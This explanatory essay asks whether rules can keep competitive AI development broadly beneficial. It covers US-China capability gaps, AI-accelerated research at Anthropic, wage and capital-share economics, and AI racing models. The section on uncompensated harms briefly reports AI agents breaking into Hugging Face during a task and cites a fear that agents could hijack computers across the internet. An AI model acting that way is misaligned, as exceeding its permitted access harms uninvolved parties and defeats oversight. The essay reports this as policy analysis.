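# Can rules and institutions keep competitive AI development broadly beneficial over time?

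## What does it mean for rules to keep AI competition beneficial?

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from companies that compete for customers, researchers, money and computer chips. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, also compete because they expect AI to increase their wealth and military strength. In other industries, competition has often made goods cheaper and better, but it did so under laws that let injured customers claim damages and inspectors shut dangerous factories. Whether competition in AI will bring similar benefits depends on what effects it has under such laws, and on whether the laws stay in force as competition continues.

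### Who competes, and how fast

An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from very large amounts of data, a process called training. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Few companies do this because it costs so much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three "frontier champions" in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

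The Chinese field includes large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them publish their best work as open models, which anyone can download and run for free. That has made Chinese models popular abroad, but it's a hard way to earn money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together take in about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Open models are also hard to regulate, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but nobody can recall a model that is already on thousands of private computers.

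Estimates of how far China trails the AI frontier depend on the measure used. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the gap at six to seven months. It also estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, for instance by distillation (training their models on the answers of stronger American models) or by copying methods that American labs have already shown to work. If that's right, how fast Chinese developers progress depends a good deal on how fast American ones do.

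Other measures give a different picture. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on one standard test against 83.4 for Anthropic's, a gap that was down from 15% earlier in the year. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. For open models, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relays an estimate of about 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on hacking and computer defence alone. The percentages and the months don't necessarily conflict, because a few points on one test may represent many months of work or very few. Months are probably more useful to lawmakers, who want to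 know how soon an ability that one American company has will appear elsewhere.

The whole field is also moving quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need about a third of the computing for the same result. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to ten. At that rate, if a law took two years to go from draft to enforcement, developers would by then have a hundred times the effective compute they had when it was drafted.

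Prices fall at a similar speed. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed test score dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and another that found a factor of 13. So a small firm or a criminal may soon be able to afford an ability that only a rich company can pay for this year. These trends don't show how much society will change. Genewein and colleagues allow that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", about as disruptive as the internet and slow enough for people to adapt.

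AI now does part of the work of building AI, and the best outside evidence on how much is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Since October 2025, the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.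 People still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

The estimate of a twofold speed-up is uncertain, and METR itself allows for anything between 1.3 and 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. The index relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, and a lot of real work has none. Employees who answered informal polls put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. It seems fair to believe that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, but unwise to rely on any exact multiple.

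### Rules, regimes and power

A street of restaurants that compete for the same diners is enough to explain most of the vocabulary.

An **institution** is a lasting rule, or the body that makes or enforces it, which shapes what people and firms can gain from their actions. A rule that kitchens with rats must close is an institution, and so is the town health department that enforces it. An owner who skips pest control saves a little money and can undercut neighbouring restaurants, but the rule means the owner also risks losing the whole business.

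A **regulatory regime** is a set of rules on one activity together with the agency, budget and penalties that enforce them. On the street, that means the food code plus the inspectors, their salaries and the fines. If the town lays off its inspectors, the code remains but most of the regime is gone. Plenty of AI rules have no agency, budget or penalties behind them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic said in November 2026 it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. This rule may last, but the company set it for itself and can shorten the wait.

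The **fixed framework** is the assumption that property, contract, tax, liability and safety law stay the same while the technology changes. Someone who predicts what delivery apps will do to the street, taking the food code, the leases and the sales tax as given, is making this assumption. It is a sensible simplification over a year or two, but conclusions about a thirty-year period depend heavily on it, and people who use it often don't say so.

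An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a cook and a diner may both be happy with the price of a grilled meal, but neither pays for the laundry that the smoke ruins in the flat upstairs.

That neighbour also shows the difference between **formal power**, which is what the law allows a person to decide, and **effective power**, which is what the person can actually bring about. The neighbour has the right to sue over the smoke, but that right is worth very little if a lawyer costs more than a year's rent. A rise in legal fees can make it worth even less without any change in the law.

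### Three tests of "broadly beneficial"

"Broadly beneficial" can mean almost anything, so it needs tests that an outcome could fail. An outcome must pass three tests to qualify.

The first is that most people gain materially. Average income doesn't show whether they do. Suppose ten people earn 10 each, AI doubles their total income from 100 to 200, and one person takes all of the increase. The average has doubled, but nine people have gained nothing, so the outcome fails. Falling prices also help people, so they count alongside income. Someone who could never afford a tutor may get a decent AI tutor for very little money while a human tutor loses a living, and both effects should be counted.

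The second test is that competition does not cause large harms that nobody compensates. Every industry does some damage, and the test allows it when courts or insurers compensate the victims. The harder cases are harms too large for any company to pay for. Earlier in 2026, AI agents (programs that act on computers by themselves) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the agents' task. The damage was small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, and the figure is not based on any measurement. Still, a loss that large would fall mostly on people who had no say in how the agents were trained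 or tested.

The third test is whether ordinary people keep the power to change the rules. The first two concern money and safety, and without this power those benefits may not last. Suppose one company pays every resident of a town a generous sum each year and harms nobody. The town passes the first two tests, but if the residents can't stop the company from cutting the payment, it will keep passing only as long as the company chooses to be generous.

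This test concerns effective power, which depends on information as well as votes. A legislature with full formal power to limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI can't do much with it if it doesn't know how fast they are going. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in his reply to METR that outsiders and policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, which carried his reply, adds that METR compared a risk report Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

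### Two questions that people run together

There are two separate questions here: whether competition works well if the rules hold, and whether the rules will hold. On the restaurant street, the first question is whether diners eat well and cheaply when inspectors visit every kitchen. The second is whether inspectors will still visit in twenty years, once the restaurants pay most of the town's taxes and the next town has offered them a less strict code.

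People often confuse evidence about whether competition is beneficial under working rules with evidence about whether those rules will last. Two centuries of rising living standards in market economies are good evidence on the first question. They are weaker evidence on the second, because the countries people usually have in mind are the ones where law held up. Conversely, when a lobby guts a rule, that shows that rules can fail, but not how competition would have gone with the rule intact.

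A little probability makes the separation exact. Write B for a broadly beneficial outcome and H for rules that hold. Then:

P(B) = P(B | H) × P(H) + P(B | not H) × (1 − P(H))

In an invented example, a person is 90% sure that competition turns out well if the rules hold, gives it a 20% chance if they don't, and thinks the rules have an even chance of holding. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55%. This person has great faith in competition under rules but should still be nervous. Raising the 90% to 100% would add 5 points to the total, while raising the chance that the rules hold from 50% to 60% would add 7. The formula is a simplification, because real rules can partly hold. But it separates the question of whether competition works under rules from the question of whether the rules will hold, so that a confident answer to one isn't mistaken for an answer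 to both.

Competition affects each of these separate questions. Rivalry with China is the clearest case, because it serves as a reason not to have a rule at all. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the American lead would have to be before the country could comfortably regulate the speed of AI. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against such rules, whatever the benchmarks show. ChinaTalk's article on the gap weakens that argument, since a follower that learns from the leader would also slow down somewhat if the leader did. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei grants that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom on safety, but says it can also drive a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a careful rival because recruits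 and customers prefer that rival. Amodei runs one of the competing companies, so he has an interest in this being true.

On one view, the law will remain effective as AI develops. Rich countries kept their courts and elections as they adopted railways, electricity and the internet, and the owners of AI companies need enforceable contracts and secure property as much as anyone does. When a rule has failed badly, voters and legislators have often noticed the damage and replaced it with a better one.

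On the other view, laws will gradually lose their force, often without being repealed. Any firm or country can gain an edge by loosening a rule that slows it down, and its rivals then feel they must do the same. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This gives another reason to expect laws to weaken, since the powerful have followed rules partly because they needed other people's work, and AI may end that need.

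## When does competition under fixed rules spread the gains from AI?

If the rules stay fixed and courts and inspectors keep enforcing them, gains from AI can reach people who own no part of an AI company in two ways. As buyers, they pay less for whatever AI makes cheaper. As workers, they earn more if AI makes an hour of their work more valuable. Lower prices depend mostly on how hard sellers compete, and higher wages on what machines still can't do.

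### Cheaper goods and better-paid work

AI lowers prices in the shops only if firms compete at every stage of the supply chain. Suppose a translation agency spends 100 on translating a long contract and charges 110, and AI then cuts the cost to 20. An agency with no rivals can still charge about 110 and keep the difference. If a dozen agencies have the same AI, they will undercut each other until the price is not far above 20, and clients will get nearly all of the saving. If those clients are importers, their own customers will get none of it unless importers compete too.

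*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) uses the term "innovator rents" for whatever innovators earn beyond the cost of innovating. Innovators keep these rents for as long as rivals find it hard to enter the market. Antitrust law can shorten that time, and patents lengthen it. In one of the paper's models, a longer patent hurts workers by keeping prices high for longer and by giving innovators more reason to build machines that replace workers.

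The costs of AI favour big sellers because training a model is very expensive, while running it for one more customer costs very little. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, warns that such advantages of scale may leave a few firms dominant.

Workers gain when machines can't do much without them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, illustrates this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when hammers are plentiful, they lose value and hands become more valuable. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until water is plentiful, its price falls so far that the owners together earn less than before, and everyone else drinks for almost nothing. They think roughly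 the same thing happened to the owners of factories and machines for most of modern history.

### Why a falling share is not a falling wage

Economists often describe the choice between machines and workers with this production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the quantity of machines (including AI) and L is the quantity of work. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of machines in production. The number r determines how easily machines replace workers, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker.

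If firms compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of work adds to output, and labour's share of income is (1 − a)L^r divided by the expression in square brackets. With a = 0.4, L = 1 and one unit of machines, output is 1, workers get 60% of it, and the wage is 0.60. Now suppose machines increase to 10 units while the number of workers stays the same.

| Case | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of machine owners |
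|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: K = 1, a = 0.4 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | 1.56 | 94% | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| K = 10, elasticity 2 | 3.48 | 32% | 1.12 | 2.36 |
| K = 10, elasticity 2, a = 0.8 | 7.45 | 7% | 0.55 | 6.91 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the bracket is 0.4/10 + 0.6, or 0.64. Output is 1/0.64, about 1.56, and the labour share is 0.6/0.64, about 94%. The wage is the product of the two, about 1.46. The owners have ten times as many machines as before but earn a quarter as much from them in total, like the people with the oases.

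At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the bracket comes to 0.4 × √10 + 0.6, or about 1.86. Output is the square of that, 3.48, and labour's share drops to about 32%. The wage still rises from 0.60 to about 1.12, because 32% of 3.48 is more than 60% of 1. So a falling labour share doesn't by itself show that workers are getting poorer. They may still have reason to mind, because the owners' income rises almost sixfold, and when both groups bid for the same beachfront or the same politician's attention, workers will lose more often than before.

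In both of those cases there were more machines, but they did the same kinds of work. AI also takes over tasks that only people could do before, which roughly corresponds to a higher a in this formula. The last row of the table keeps the ten machines and the elasticity of 2 but doubles a to 0.8. Output more than doubles again, but the wage falls to 0.55, below where it started. Higher output makes the remaining human work more valuable, but in this case not by enough to make up for the tasks that workers have lost. Building more machines would slowly raise the wage, back to 0.60 with about 12 units of machines and to 1.12 with about 45. Wages therefore depend on how fast companies automate tasks compared with how fast they build machines.

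The formula treats all workers as one group, so it can't show a translator losing her livelihood while an electrician's pay doubles. It also doesn't determine which elasticity to use. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not replaced American workers easily. Another economist reckons that most estimates are well below 1. But those studies end in 2017 and describe machines that couldn't write a letter or a computer program, so they may be a poor guide to AI.

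### Would inequality grow without limit?

Trammell and Patel expect that AI will eventually make the elasticity high. In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes break it up, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more machines meant higher wages, but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do every job.

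In that future, another robot is useful no matter how many there already are, so owners can keep adding robots without driving down what each one earns, and nearly all income goes to the owners. Ownership is far more unequal than pay. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think that if all income came from robots, the income Gini might level off at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and got the same returns.

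They doubt that inequality would level off, because the rich save more and get better returns. A large investor can pay for research and buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small differences in returns compound. If one family earns 10% a year, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's will be two and a half times its starting value after 50 years and more than six times after a century. Today someone born with nothing can earn a wage and save from it, but full automation would end that. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to give underused workers better equipment.

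Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners could put the next robot factory wherever taxes were lowest. They calculate that at a 5% interest rate, an investor who redirects all new investment from a high-tax country to a low-tax one needs about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other. At 100%, this takes less than a year.

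The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share is far from a share of 100%. Reaching 100% would require either that people have no advantage left in any task or that capital grow forever. People build machines only if the machines earn enough to cover their loss of value plus some reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware loses value fast because next year's is better. If it loses 30% a year, a new machine has to earn about 33% of its value a year to be worth building, however many machines already exist. If new machines can't earn that much, building stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80%.

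In the production function, labour's share depends heavily on the return that machines must earn. If a = 0.4, the elasticity is 2 and one unit of machines costs one unit of output, the yearly return on an extra machine falls as machines multiply, but never below 16%. If machines only have to earn 8%, owners never stop building them and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If machines have to earn 33%, owners stop at about two units, and workers still get 52% of income. But if a is 0.8, the return never falls below 64%, so owners keep building even when machines have to earn 33%. Fast progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return they must earn and supports Albrecht's case. It also lets machines do more tasks, which raises a and supports Trammell and Patel's case. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

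Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt the people it's meant to help, at least during the decades when wages still matter. Savers who can't get the return they want will spend their money instead of building machines, and with fewer machines each worker produces less. In the example with the 33% bar, a 20% tax on everything machines earn, with no deduction for their loss of value, cuts the stock of machines from about 2.0 to 0.9 and the wage from 0.70 to 0.59. Even if workers got all the revenue, they would end up with only 0.66. A tax that let owners deduct the loss of value would do much less harm, but it would raise very little money. A worldwide agreement wouldn't solve this, because savers can escape the tax without moving anything abroad.

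Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, raises different doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and who owns the robots hardly matters. He also finds it implausible that property law would stay the same in such a world. He expects people to find new work, as they have before. In 1810, 81% of American workers farmed, and two centuries later about 1% did, mostly because machines had replaced them. He thinks people will still want human company, art and podcasts because they come from humans.

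The first of these arguments doesn't explain how the gains would reach people who can't pay. A robot that can build a house for anyone will not build one for them unless its owner or the government decides that it should. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi makes this point against people who trust markets alone, but adds that a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable in such a rich world. The farming example is good evidence about machines that replace one kind of work and leave others open, but full automation would, by definition, leave none open.

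Thompson's point about human company is stronger, because it challenges the premise. If customers insist on a human teacher or musician, machines can't supply what they want, and the people who can will earn more as everything else gets cheaper. Patel replies, as relayed by thezvi, that he doesn't see why restaurants and sport would hold back the growth of capital elsewhere. Both may be right, since a musician could live very well and still own almost none of the world's wealth.

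Trammell and Patel's conclusion seems to follow from their premises, and thezvi agrees, though he thinks the scenario is absurd. But the premises include that AI replaces all human work and that the law protects fortunes of any size, even from AIs that might try to take them. Albrecht's middle case, in which capital takes a growing share of income but wages still matter, looks like the better guide to the coming decades.

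### When winners can compensate losers

If AI makes an economy richer, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz ask when this is really possible. They begin by imagining that people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Everyone would want a contract under which the lucky pay the unlucky, so everyone would gain from new technology. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because nobody can write a contract about an invention that doesn't exist yet. Redistribution substitutes for the missing insurance, so Korinek and Stiglitz see it as repairing the market rather than interfering with it.

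Without the insurance, a government can always leave everybody better off if redistributing money costs little and markets otherwise work well. If taxes and transfers waste too much, it can't fully compensate the losers, who then have good reason to oppose the technology. If markets work badly to begin with, a new technology may leave some people worse off whatever the government does.

In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, machines replace workers perfectly. At first, each new machine shifts income from workers to the owners of older kinds of capital. In the long run, anyone can build more machines, so the gains go to the owners of things nobody can make more of, such as land. A government can tax land without reducing the supply of it. But Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources earn about 5% of total income, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time. A capital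 tax could raise more, but in Korinek and Stiglitz's second model it can make up for workers' losses only if owners don't respond by building far fewer machines. Albrecht expects that they would build far fewer, and much of the disagreement over taxing capital is about how strongly savers respond.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026). As long as AI is only a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, they expect its share of income to rise for a while and then shrink. The tasks that still need people limit total output, so people are paid well to do them. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls to zero and the income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital, because hardware is harder to copy than software.

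A tax on the use of AI software, which many people suggest first, therefore works worst in the long run. It may reduce inequality for a few years, but the software becomes so abundant that it earns a shrinking share of income. Taxes on capital, including chips and robots, would stay effective for longer, as would schemes that give every citizen some capital. Growiec and colleagues think consumption taxes could do well during the transition because they discourage investment less. These taxes would fail later if AI systems consumed much of the economy's output, since no human consumer would pay tax on that output.

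Growiec and colleagues distinguish universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, from the tax that funds it. Suppose one person has 10 and another has 90. Giving each of them 10 leaves the gap at 80. If a 20% tax on both incomes funds the payments, they end up with 18 and 82, and the gap narrows to 64. Most of the equalising comes from the tax. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects, and they assume that AI stays under human control.

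Most of these proposals would need new laws. Existing tax laws already spread some of the gains, but they collect a smaller share of income as it moves from workers to owners, because governments generally tax capital more lightly than wages. If a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of capital income, its revenue falls from 26% of income to about 23% when the labour share falls from 60% to 32%, as in the example with an elasticity of 2. But income has grown 3.5 times in that example, so the government still collects about three times as much as before. Legislators could therefore pay for a lot of compensation without changing the tax code, if they chose to spend the money that way.

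### Britain's long wait

The British industrial revolution is the usual test of how long workers may have to wait to share in the gains from new technology. The best-known figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen also found that profits rose from 20% of national income to over 40% by the middle of the 19th century, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half.

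Allen's model of the economy explains the slow start in wage growth without the bad harvests, war and grain tariffs that some historians blame. New technology required more capital than Britain had, so the rate of profit rose from around 10% to over 20%. Factory owners saved and invested much of this profit. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise along with output. In this account, the profits that made the country so unequal also paid for the machines that later raised wages. It also means that workers can wait a very long time for higher wages even when their labor is needed to run the machines, because somebody has to build the machines first.

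Eleven years later Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected part of this. Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and newer data give about 38%. More importantly, Crafts separated two measures of the real wage. The first compares wages with the cost of living, which is what matters to workers. The second compares wages with the prices of what the country produces, which is the comparison needed to work out labour's share of income. Those prices rose less than the cost of living, partly because cotton cloth and other exports were getting much cheaper. By the second measure, wage growth since 1780 had overtaken growth in output per worker by 1850, at 65% against 54%. Crafts's estimate of labour's share rises from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen's falls to 44%. The share going to profits also grew, at the expense of landlords.

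Crafts also points out that the population was growing three times as fast as before. He estimates that such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was a good result. Other historians find that what wages could buy rose by 35% or even 46% between 1780 and 1840, although Crafts prefers the lower figures. It's therefore doubtful that British capitalists got rich by taking a larger share of income at workers' expense. But on the figures that Allen and Crafts prefer, workers' purchasing power still grew by less than 0.3% a year for 60 years, which is longer than most of them lived. An economy can therefore make most people materially better off over 120 years while barely doing so for two generations within that period.

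The later boom in British wages is weaker evidence for fixed rules than it looks, because it came after the rules had changed. In 1846, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs on grain that had kept food expensive.

### Who has gained so far

Competition is pushing AI developers to pass savings on to customers quickly. At the rates Genewein and colleagues cite, a task that cost a dollar a year ago now costs between 8 and 20 cents. Because open models soon catch up, a company has only about six months to charge a premium for a new ability.

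That is very good for buyers, but Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are deliberately keeping prices low while they grow, in which case some prices may go back up. Customers who always move to the newest model also don't see their bills fall as fast as the price of what last year's models could do. And the figures cover only the step from developers to their direct customers, not any later steps.

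The savings are hard to find in data for the wider economy. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports from the same agency's data that hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, which is about half as much. Those data imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year, so AI hasn't visibly lowered the cost of living, even if it has made tasks such as drafting a letter cheaper. Crafts's warning applies here, because the pay figure is adjusted for consumer prices, and adjusting it for the prices of what businesses sell might give a different result.

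Meanwhile, labour's share of US output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics described as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share averaged about 55.6% this decade and was 53.6% in the first quarter, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, which relays a report by Fortune. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave an even lower figure, but the Bureau has probably revised it upward since, because otherwise the third quarter would not be the lowest. If workers still had the decade's average share of today's output, their pay would be about 5% higher.

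Workers' share of income has also fallen on a second measure. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the Commerce Department put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Raymond Robertson, an economist quoted by UA.News, blames automation and a shift of income towards capital. But labour's share has been declining in rich countries for decades, and Growiec and colleagues say AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding. The pattern resembles a mild version of the case with an elasticity of 2, in which labour's share falls while the wage rises, but a few years of unusually high profits unrelated to AI would look the same.

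The job figures don't show clearly whether AI is displacing workers either. Layoffs barely changed in September 2026, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs, more than in August. Workers seldom quit when they expect trouble finding another job. But American employers created only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million the year before. Some of the slowdown may come from a shortage of workers, because the number of foreign-born workers has dropped by more than a million since January 2025. National totals could also hide losses among young people. A firm that uses AI for work it used to give to beginners can stop hiring them without laying anyone off.

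The gains from ownership are reaching the fewest people. A few American companies take in far more money than their Chinese rivals, and ordinary savers have had little chance to own part of them. When Trammell and Patel wrote, an American couldn't buy shares in the frontier developer xAI through an ordinary workplace pension account, though the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Savers do own a little of the industry indirectly, because public companies such as Microsoft hold stakes in private ones. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. So far, these people have had cheap or free AI tools and, if they are in work, perhaps a small rise in real pay. They share in the profits only through taxes and public services.

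## Does competition push developers to skimp on safety, and can fixed rules stop it?

Cheaper goods and better pay are not enough to make competition broadly beneficial if it also causes large harms that nobody compensates. Competition can cause such harms because precautions take time. A developer that tests a new model for two months may lose customers to one that tests for two weeks, and many of the people an unsafe model hurts will not be customers of either developer.

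### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

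Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes full precautions, it scores 0.5 (1.5 minus a safety level of 1), and B can beat it by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.7. The teams then keep cutting in response to each other until B has no precautions left and scores 1.2. A wins with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, although A would have been perfectly safe without a rival.

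In general, B gains by overtaking whenever A's safety level is higher than A's lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, B still gets half the value of a working AI when A wins, so it gives up earlier. A can then keep a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have. With µ = 2, they give these results:

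| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk here, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But if skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that saw no need to skimp.

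More surprisingly, teams in this model can take more risks when they know each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. The model gives teams information only about capability, with no way to inspect a rival's precautions or punish it for cutting them, so its result should not be taken literally to mean that published test scores make AI more dangerous.

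### What newer models and experiments change

The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own pace, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so each has a selfish reason to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result by saying that permanent racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high. Firms are also more willing to hold back if they care more about distant profits or if safety research is fast. However, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance their AI.

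In this newer model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace, presumably because a firm can respond only to cheating it can see. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists observable actions among the usual conditions for cooperation between rivals who compete repeatedly. So it may be better for rivals to know little about each other if they choose only once, but a lot if they can keep reacting to each other. AI developers release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the second case seems closer to their situation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model whose result is consistent with the old one's: dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

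*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety as something that players learn over time. The chance of a safe AI after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If λ is 0.2, the chance is 33% after two years and 63% after five, so finishing after two years instead of five nearly halves it. The model has only two players, who are identical and cannot choose how much to spend on safety research.

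Real people have also played such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players made unsafe choices when they fell behind. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the payoffs of a race of this kind. A safe move costs money and advances a player one step, while an unsafe move advances the player one and a half steps and adds to the risk of a setback that strikes only the leader. These rules give a trailing player little to lose, so unsafe play by people who are behind is unsurprising, but a company that is running out of money is in much the same position.

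### Adding a rule

Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.8 in the race between A and B. If B obeys, it can score at most 0.4, so A can take full precautions and still win with 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to zero. A rule that binds B lets A be careful, which is one reason why a leading company might honestly want regulation. (A national law may not bind a foreign B.)

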